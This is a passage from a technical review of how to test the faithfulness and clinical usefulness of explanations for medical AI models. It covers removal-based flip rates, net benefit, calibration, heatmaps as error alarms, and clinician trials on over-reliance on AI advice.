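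$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3.$$

The score is 22 when all three are present. SHAP gives $A_1$ and $A_2$ an importance of 6 each and $A_3$ an importance of 10. But $A_3$ can't affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those is enough to reach a score of 1 without it.

Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score gives importances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This is better, but SHAP gives the same importances for a different system whose score is $A_1A_2$. Reversing the original system's decision requires removing both $A_1$ and $A_2$, whereas removing either one reverses the other system's decision.

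Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore define an explanation of a decision as a set of features whose removal changes the decision, with no smaller set inside it that would do the same. A decision can have several such explanations. At a threshold of 0.5, the decision on the invented X-ray with a hospital token, lettering and an opacity has only one explanation, the token together with the lettering. Removing the opacity alone doesn't change the decision.

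### When nothing flips

*Towards Transparent AI* interprets a low flip rate as a sign that the top-ranked word was not decisive. That may be right, but a word or region can affect the score without being decisive, as the swollen calf did in the embolism case. Removing the highlighted region cut patient A's odds of disease from 9 to 1.5 without changing the decision. A lack of flips therefore doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful, especially when the margins are large or the evidence is redundant.

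Removing all the evidence may not reverse a decision that the hospital would make without any evidence, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues call the default decision. In the ADNEX data, a calibrated model given no information about a woman's tumour would return 0.49, far above the 10% threshold, so it would still recommend advanced surgery. In these data, a removal test is more informative for women whom the model assigned to conservative surgery, since removing the reassuring evidence should raise their scores.

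A flip can also be weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. Patient B started so close to the threshold that almost any disturbance might have changed the decision. Testers should therefore report flip rates separately for small and large starting margins, along with the average change in margin. They should also count flips in each direction, because removing evidence for a disease shouldn't make the model more likely to recommend treatment.

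### How many flips happen anyway

Some decisions will flip whichever part of the input the tester removes. Removing random regions of the same size and shape as the highlighted ones gives the most direct estimate of how often this happens. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) makes this comparison, although for a software-testing model and not a medical one. In 300 cases where the model had predicted that a software test would fail, removing the three statements of code that the explanation ranked highest flipped 52.33% of the predictions, far more than the 6.00% flipped by removing three random statements.

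The control needs to follow the same procedure as the main test. A search for an edit to the top three statements that would flip the prediction succeeded in 85.7% of cases, and the same search among random statements succeeded in 10.3%. Comparing 85.7% with the 6.00% from simply removing random statements would have exaggerated the difference.

Both also need the same replacement value. In Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues' *On Thin Ice* (2025), a program altered parts of aerial photographs until a detector no longer found the seals. It succeeded in 97% of cases with a plain mask, 80% with noise and 21% with a blur.

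Changes that shouldn't affect the diagnosis give another estimate of the floor. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of checks for medical models before a hospital uses them. One is the perturbation flip rate, the share of patients for whom the model's decision changes when the same clinical facts are recorded slightly differently. The paper suggests a limit of 5%, averaged over all the changes tried.

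The test used 2,000 synthetic patients and either added small random errors to their records or multiplied every age by 1.05 or 1.06. On average, a change flipped the decision for 6.4% of patients, and the rates for single changes ranged from 2.5% to 10.1%. The ranking of patients hardly changed, so most of the flips were probably among patients near the decision threshold. But not all the changes were harmless, since multiplying age by 1.05 turns a 60-year-old into a 63-year-old, whose risk should be a little higher.

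The floor also depends on the threshold. On records of almost 100,000 hospital stays by people with diabetes, the average flip rate was only 0.04%. But Bellibatlu and colleagues used 0.50 as their reference threshold, and moving it within the range 0.10 to 0.90 changed the decision for up to 49.1% of patients. Probably few of these patients scored near 0.50, so the model could look very stable at that threshold and still be unstable at 0.10.

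*RISED* also includes a check of explanations, but Bellibatlu and colleagues say it does not test faithfulness. It measures how often a patient's most important feature, according to SHAP, is also among the three most important features overall.

Ahmed proposes a related check for written cases, in which removing a secondary symptom should hardly change the diagnosis. This is a sensible requirement for a good model but a poor control for an explanation, because a faithful explanation has to include even a secondary symptom if the model relies on it.

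Training the model again can also change decisions. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of their models 100 times and measured how often two versions disagreed about a patient. If 90 of the 100 versions recommend treatment and 10 don't, this decision flip rate is

$$\frac{2\times 90\times 10}{100\times 99}=0.18.$$

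In simulated data, Miller and Blume looked at patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%. When they trained a larger neural network on a new sample of 500 patients each time, the middle 95% of its predictions for one such patient spanned 49 percentage points on average. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the figure was 26 points. When they kept the training data fixed and changed only the random elements of training, the neural network's predictions still spanned 14 points. With so few training patients, changing the sample clearly caused more variation than changing the random elements, although Miller and Blume call the two sources comparable.

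They then predicted deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from GUSTO-I, a large trial. About 7% of the patients died, and the threshold was also about 7%. The neural network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but many of their predictions stayed above the threshold in every version, so the decisions didn't flip. Flips were concentrated near the threshold, as in the simulation.

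To use these rates as a baseline, a tester measures them all on the same patients at the same threshold. The flip rate for highlighted regions should exceed the rates for random regions and for harmless changes by more than sampling error. The flip rate from retraining needs more cautious interpretation because a heatmap explains one trained model, and can be faithful to it even if another training run would have led to a different decision. The heatmap may still be right if chance differences between training runs change more treatment decisions than removing the highlighted regions does.

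Some published tests of explanations already use random removal. The other two rates come from research on model stability, and comparing them with an explanation's flip rate combines existing tools.

### Counting the consequences

A flip rate treats a cancelled operation the same way whether or not the patient had cancer. Net benefit takes the true diagnosis into account:

$$\text{NB}(t)=\frac{\text{TP}}{n}-\frac{\text{FP}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

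TP is the number of patients with the disease whom the model flags (true positives), and FP is the number without the disease whom it flags (false positives). The weight $t/(1-t)$ equals $H/B$, so at a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the threshold is 10%. A tester counts the flagged patients for the intact scans, then after removing the highlighted regions, and then after removing random regions of the same size instead:

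| Scans | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 180 | 0.060 |
| Highlighted regions removed | 50 | 90 | 0.040 |
| Random regions removed | 78 | 180 | 0.058 |

Removing the highlighted regions lowers net benefit by 0.020, which is equivalent to missing 20 more patients with the disease per 1,000 patients, with no change in false positives. The model misses 30 more, but it also produces 90 fewer false positives, which offset 10 of those missed cases. Removing random regions lowers net benefit by only 0.002, so the highlighted regions contributed much more to the model's clinical value than random ones did.

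Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rewrites net benefit in terms of the patients whom the model flags:

$$\text{NB}(t)=\frac{\text{share flagged}}{1-t}\,\big(\text{disease rate among the flagged}-t\big).$$

In the example, removing the highlighted regions lowers net benefit because the model then flags 140 patients instead of 260. The disease rate among flagged patients rises from 31% to 36%, so someone who looked only at this rate would conclude that the model had improved.

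Net benefit also needs to be compared with that of treating everyone and treating no one. Both strategies score zero in the invented example. The ADNEX study found 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold. Giving all the women advanced surgery would have scored almost as high, at 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer.

### Why net benefit doesn't measure faithfulness

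Net benefit measures the clinical consequences of removing evidence, and it can rise even when the explanation is faithful. Suppose a heatmap correctly marks a hospital token that raises the scores of healthy patients. Removing the token reduces true positives from 80 to 75 and false positives from 180 to 90, so net benefit rises from 0.060 to 0.065. A tester who expected a faithful heatmap to mark useful evidence would reject this one, even though it correctly showed that the model relied on a shortcut.

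Net benefit can also stay the same while many decisions change. Suppose removing a region lowers true positives from 80 to 70 and false positives from 180 to 90. At least 100 patients get a different decision, but at a threshold probability of 10%, the loss from fewer true positives exactly offsets the gain from fewer false positives. The flip rate would show that the model used the region.

Researchers therefore need to report the two measures together. Unlike the harm-weighted score that Xu and colleagues used for language models, net benefit accounts for whether each new decision is right. However, it requires a confirmed diagnosis for every patient. Researchers normally use it to evaluate models on intact data. Recalculating it after removing the highlighted regions is another combination of existing tools, and the result can't replace an ordinary test of faithfulness.

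### Scores that stop being probabilities

A 10% threshold has its intended meaning only if the score is calibrated. In the ADNEX data, 23% more women had cancer than the model had predicted, so some women with a true risk above 10% would have scored below 10%. Hoessly explains how miscalibration reduces net benefit. When a model underestimates risk, some patients who should be treated are not, and using the model can be worse than treating everyone. Overestimation leads to the treatment of low-risk patients, which can make using the model worse than treating no one. Calibration can also differ between hospitals, so a threshold that works in one may not work in another.

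A model that is calibrated on intact scans may not be calibrated on scans with evidence removed. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured this problem on everyday photographs and tabular data in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant chosen on intact inputs. For a vision transformer given partly blanked-out photographs, it raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306.

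Their method, ReCalX, groups altered inputs by how much is missing and finds a separate constant for each group. This reduced the largest error to 0.008. Decker and colleagues point out that the correction never changes which class gets the highest score. With two classes, decisions therefore stay the same at a threshold of 50%, but they can change at 10%. If the constant for patient B's altered scan were 1.2, the score would rise from 0.08 to 0.12, and the decision would no longer flip.

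The right score depends on the claim being tested. The hospital's software would act on the uncorrected 0.08, so that is the score to use for claims about the installed system. The corrected 0.12 is a better estimate of the probability of disease given the remaining evidence. If the flip rate depends heavily on the correction, the tester should report it both with and without the correction.

A drop in net benefit can also come from poor calibration alone. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest comparing a model's net benefit with the highest value that recalibration could achieve. The same comparison would help after an ablation. Suppose removing a region lowers net benefit from 0.060 to 0.040 at a threshold of 10%, but lowering the cut-off on the altered scans to 0.06, while keeping the 9:1 weighting, raises it to 0.055. Most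 of the loss came from scores that were too low, and only a little from missing information. The tester should choose the cut-off on one set of patients and measure its net benefit on another, because the best of many cut-offs will look good partly by chance.

### A range of thresholds

Testing only one threshold can make an explanation look more or less important than it is. Patient B's decision flips at 10% but not at 5% or 20%. If many patients have scores like B's, a heatmap that affects many decisions at one hospital may affect few at another that uses the same model with a different threshold.

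Researchers usually plot net benefit as a decision curve, over the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. The ADNEX model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one throughout the range from 5% to 40%. A tester can draw separate curves for intact scans, scans without the highlighted regions and scans without random regions, and plot the three flip rates (for highlighted, random and harmless changes) over the same range. Clinicians should agree on the range before anyone sees the results, since a tester could otherwise choose the threshold at which a favoured heatmap does best.

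Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured how many decisions change when the threshold moves and the patient's data stay the same. At most 9.8% changed for a diabetes model whose inputs included a blood-sugar test, and at most 64.2% for a heart-disease model based on a telephone survey. They count more than 10% as a failure, which seems too strict for thresholds ranging from 10% to 90%, because lowering a threshold from 50% to 10% is supposed to bring more patients into treatment. The results are still a useful warning that a flip rate measured at one threshold may not apply at another.

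Millard and colleagues show that averaging a decision curve into a single number requires an assumption about how the harms and benefits at different thresholds compare. Net benefit always counts a true positive as 1, so moving from a threshold of 10% to one of 40% raises the weight of a false positive from 1/9 to 2/3. But a clinician might prefer 40% because the treatment does more harm or because it does less good, and if it does less good, a true positive is worth less than before. Anyone who wants one number for an explanation therefore has to state how often each threshold will apply and how much a correct treatment is worth at each.

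## Whether explanations help catch wrong diagnoses

A heatmap can be faithful and still not help a radiologist decide whether the diagnosis is right. If a model mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, a faithful heatmap marks the skin fold. The radiologist benefits only if she recognises the fold, and she might have done so without the heatmap. To study whether explanations help, some researchers use a computer to check whether heatmaps for wrong diagnoses look different from those for right ones. Others give clinicians right and wrong advice, with various explanations, and count the clinicians' mistakes.

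### Heatmaps as an error alarm

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, took the first approach. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model could flag up to 12 findings per X-ray, which gave 303,768 decisions per model about whether to flag a finding. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the hospital, so a warning about the wrong ones would have been useful.

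Their candidate for such a warning was anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest. A program outlines the lungs and heart, draws a slightly larger region around them, and computes

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the heatmap's positive values inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}.$$

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. The division is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently.

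Chapagai and colleagues then measured how well enrichment separates correct flags from wrong ones. They used an AUC, here the chance that a random correct flag has a higher enrichment than a random wrong one. For comparison, they did the same with the size of the model's margin, its distance from the decision threshold in log-odds. Finally, they built an error detector from the margin and from how well the model's scores for a film and its mirror image agreed. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment. These are the results for flagged findings, using Grad-CAM heatmaps:

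| Model and hospital | AUC of the margin | AUC of enrichment | Change in the detector's AUC from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional network, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional network, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
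| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment performed close to chance in every case except the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding enrichment hardly helped the detector, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any hospital, for either wrong flags or missed findings.

In Hanoi, enrichment made the convolutional network's detector worse because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. Flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH, so the detector had learned to rate them as less likely to be correct, but in Hanoi they were more often right. LIME and SHAP heatmaps showed a similar change, so Grad-CAM alone didn't cause it.

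Most of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. Within single findings, the median AUC of enrichment was close to chance, at 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. For example, the convolutional network flagged infiltration (a vague term for a hazy patch in the lung) 195 times in Hanoi, although only 58 films had one, so at least 137 of the flags were wrong. These flags also had some of the least concentrated heatmaps there, so low enrichment was partly a marker of a finding that the network reported too often. A hospital can't know in advance which findings a model will overreport, so it can't rely on a rule fitted elsewhere.

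The limit of 0.011 applies only to a detector fitted at the NIH. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted it with labelled films from each hospital, enrichment still didn't help detect wrong flags, but it improved detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the six combinations of model and hospital. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated heatmaps than those correctly left unflagged, probably because the evidence in the chest was often just too weak to reach the threshold.

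Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should use its labelled films to reset the thresholds instead. At the NIH threshold, the convolutional network's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it flagged one of 121 films with edema. It still ranked the films fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the missed cases. The margin also helped somewhat in identifying wrong flags. In Hanoi, 57% of all flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%.

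### A heatmap that adds up to the score

For the convolutional network, the heatmap and the score come from the same numbers. The network's last convolutional layer produces a grid of $H\times W$ cells (10 × 10 here) with many channels, each of which responds to a different pattern. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the activity of channel $k$ in cell $(u,v)$. The network averages each channel over the grid, multiplies the average by a weight $w_{kc}$ for finding $c$, and adds up the results and a constant $b_c$, called the bias:

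$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v).$$

Here $z_c$ is the score in log-odds. The class activation map applies the same weights in each cell before any averaging, so $M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v)$. Changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=z_c-b_c.$$

The average of the map therefore equals the score minus the bias. In an invented example, a map has four cells with the values 9, 1, 0 and −2, which average 2. With a bias of −1, the score is 1 in log-odds, or a probability of 73%. A map with 2 in every cell gives the same score. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM is the same map with negative values set to zero, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect its shape. The −2 becomes 0, so the average of the displayed values plus the bias no longer equals the score.

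The total of the full map therefore can't serve as a second opinion on the diagnosis, because anyone who knows the score already knows the total. But the score doesn't determine where the values lie, so the 9 could be over the heart or over a hospital's token. Enrichment depends on location, and for flagged findings it was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so the identity doesn't explain why enrichment failed to detect errors. Chapagai and colleagues' simpler explanation is that a confident false positive also comes from strong evidence in the chest.

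The identity also guarantees faithfulness only in a limited sense. The full map divides the score correctly among the cells of the last layer, but each cell combines information from a large part of the film, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the evidence was in the pixels beneath it. The guarantee also holds only for networks that average their last layer and then apply a single set of weights. The vision transformer doesn't do this, yet enrichment was no better at detecting its errors.

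The heatmaps from both models passed the test with random weights. After the researchers randomised the final layer, the correlation between old and new heatmaps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. The result is weak for the convolutional network, because its heatmap is computed from the final layer's weights and was almost bound to change.

Enrichment is a coarse measure of plausibility. It would detect a heatmap that mostly marks a token in the corner, but a heatmap on the wrong lung can score as high as one on the correct lung. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, so the measure could catch few of them. A radiologist can compare the marked spot with what she sees there, which no measure of concentration does. The study shows that a heatmap on the chest is no reason to trust a flag, but no radiologists used the heatmaps,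 so it doesn't show how well a reader could use one.

### What an explanation could be worth

Before testing an explanation on doctors, researchers can estimate how much room for improvement there is. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, do this by comparing doctors with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each kind of patient has the disease and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value of action $a$ for a patient whose true condition is $s$, and let $x$ be the information about the patient, such as an X-ray. Then

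$$R_\varnothing=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)],\qquad R_X=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Big],\qquad \Delta=R_X-R_\varnothing.$$

$R_\varnothing$ is the ideal decision-maker's average result without seeing any patient's information, and $R_X$ is its average result with that information. Guo and colleagues call the difference $\Delta$ the theoretic value of explanation, although it is the same for every explanation. They also define the human-complementary value, which is the part of $R_X$ that an ideal decision-maker couldn't reach from the doctors' unaided decisions alone. The behavioural value is the actual change in the doctors' average result when they get the explanation.

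Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Without the X-rays, ordering a biopsy for everyone averages 0.40 and ordering none averages 0.50, so $R_\varnothing$ is 0.50. Suppose the X-rays separate the patients into two equal groups, with a 70% risk in one and a 10% risk in the other. The best policy is to biopsy only the higher-risk group, which averages 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60 across all patients, so $\Delta$ is 0.10. With real hospital records and X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated $\Delta$ at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline.

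$R_X$ limits how well a doctor can do with the same information, so a doctor who already averages 0.57 can gain at most 0.03 from any explanation. $\Delta$ doesn't limit the gain, however. A doctor who orders too many biopsies and averages 0.45 could gain 0.15. She could gain the first 0.05 just by ordering no biopsies, so a large gain in a trial may only mean that the participants started badly. The limit is higher for a doctor who knows something that isn't in $x$, such as an examination finding.

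An ideal decision-maker would already have used everything in the X-ray, so they would gain nothing from a heatmap that software computes from the X-ray and the prediction. An explanation can help only because real doctors overlook things or weigh them badly. Researchers therefore have to measure its value in experiments with people, and control for the effect of showing any explanation at all.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an earlier experiment shows how large that effect can be. Participants had to recognise fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI prediction. Highlighting the words that LIME ranked as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10 points), so much of the benefit may not have depended on what the model used. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more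 carefully or follow the AI more often.

### Clinicians with right and wrong advice

A total of 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays in 2022 with advice from a supposed AI assistant. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with a box and 85.3% with a comparison X-ray. When the advice was wrong, 23.6% were correct with a box and 26.1% with a comparison X-ray, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

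The same eight films were used with both right and wrong advice, so the fall from around 90% to around 25% shows how strongly the physicians followed it. They also agreed with the assistant faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. But every group received some explanation with the advice, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. The explanations were also simulated by radiologists, who chose the advice, the boxes and the comparison films, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to.

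Another experiment from 2022 and 2023 did include a group without explanations. It randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Some saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw image-based explanations of a commonly used type. These are the changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points:

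| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations in this experiment reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or made things worse. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have undone less than two thirds of the harm. Chapagai and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that explanations don't protect readers from a misleading model, which is a slightly stronger conclusion than the result supports.

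Results from other experiments are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the more rigorous tests of real heatmaps. Working alone, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases. This rose to 87.7% with a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

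*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports the best evidence in favour of heatmaps, an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the model's output alone. The article argues that an explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones even if it doesn't reproduce the model's reasoning. This is reasonable, and the random highlighting of hotel reviews also suggests this. But an unfaithful explanation may stop helping when the model begins to make a new kind of mistake, because the explanation need not reflect what the model is doing.

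*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) gave physicians one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each type of explanation. About half of the physicians trusted the wrong diagnoses, whatever the explanation, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the best combination, a box and a written report, 32% of the physicians' diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. But each type was tested with only one wrong diagnosis, so a single persuasive case could change the ranking.

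An explanation can expose an error only if the reader compares it with the X-ray. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recorded where people looked while they read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, people given explanations designed for checking looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. They also rejected somewhat more of the wrong advice, but the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion.

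The type of explanation also affects what a reader can check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about systems that judge how far a cancer has spread. In the interviews, one type of explanation let radiologists confirm whether a marked lesion was real, but not check how the system had got from the lesions to a stage.

### Written reasons and the cost of persuasion

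Text is more persuasive than a heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. A model's prediction was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. Each participant saw the prediction with one of four kinds of support, all of them real outputs. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

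| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that raised accuracy most when the model was right also lowered it most when the model was wrong. None of them helped people catch errors. They made people follow the model more closely, and overall accuracy rose because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with the confidence score alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held, written reasons would lower overall accuracy for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time. Simple accuracy also counts a missed melanoma the same as an unnecessary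 check of a mole, although the missed melanoma does more harm.

The written reasons could hardly have been faithful, because one model made the prediction and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, wrote reasons to support it. When the first model wrongly predicted melanoma for a harmless mole, GPT-4V described the mole's features as signs of melanoma.

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the disease in photographs of skin conditions. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The model's prediction helped them most when it came without an explanation. The researchers conclude that experienced physicians resisted the model's errors even when written reasons accompanied them. That may be true, but physicians who start at 11.5% have few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change.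 The laypeople in the other experiment had an easier task and started at 69.7%, so they had many more correct answers to lose.

In both groups, wrong predictions also did more damage when people saw them before making their own diagnosis. A hospital can address this without changing the model or its explanations by asking doctors to record a diagnosis before the software shows its own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. Some of the model's answers included a supporting citation. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. Physicians who had been right resisted its wrong answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. Citations seem to have made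 physicians more likely to agree with the model even when it was wrong, though the questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of unedited output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no clear benefit over working alone.

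Spitzer and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the plain output, so radiologists who simply copied its diagnosis would have been 5 percentage points more accurate with the step-by-step output. The 7.2-point difference is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, a trial would have to show two groups the same diagnoses, one with the reasoning and one without, and report how often each group rejected the wrong ones.

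### What regulators require

According to Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give users, such as hospitals, enough information to interpret the outputs, understand the system's limits and oversee it effectively. Developers may offer heatmaps as one way of meeting this requirement, but the Act doesn't prescribe heatmaps, SHAP or any other explanation method, so it sets no minimum faithfulness score for heatmaps.

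Barbosa and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that specific guidelines on what makes a medical system interpretable still had to be developed. They also cited an earlier review that found a similar gap in the US FDA's framework. FDA scientists have proposed four criteria for judging explanations, but these don't fill the gap because they are not agency policy and set no pass mark.

Because the European requirement concerns oversight, the most relevant evidence would be how often clinicians overrule a wrong output. A developer could measure this by giving clinicians the same correct and wrong outputs with the model's heatmap for that patient, with another patient's heatmap, and with none. If clinicians reject no more wrong outputs with the patient's own heatmap than with the other patient's, the heatmap's content isn't helping them oversee the model. The trial would also have to count the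 correct outputs they reject, because clinicians could catch more errors just by distrusting every output.
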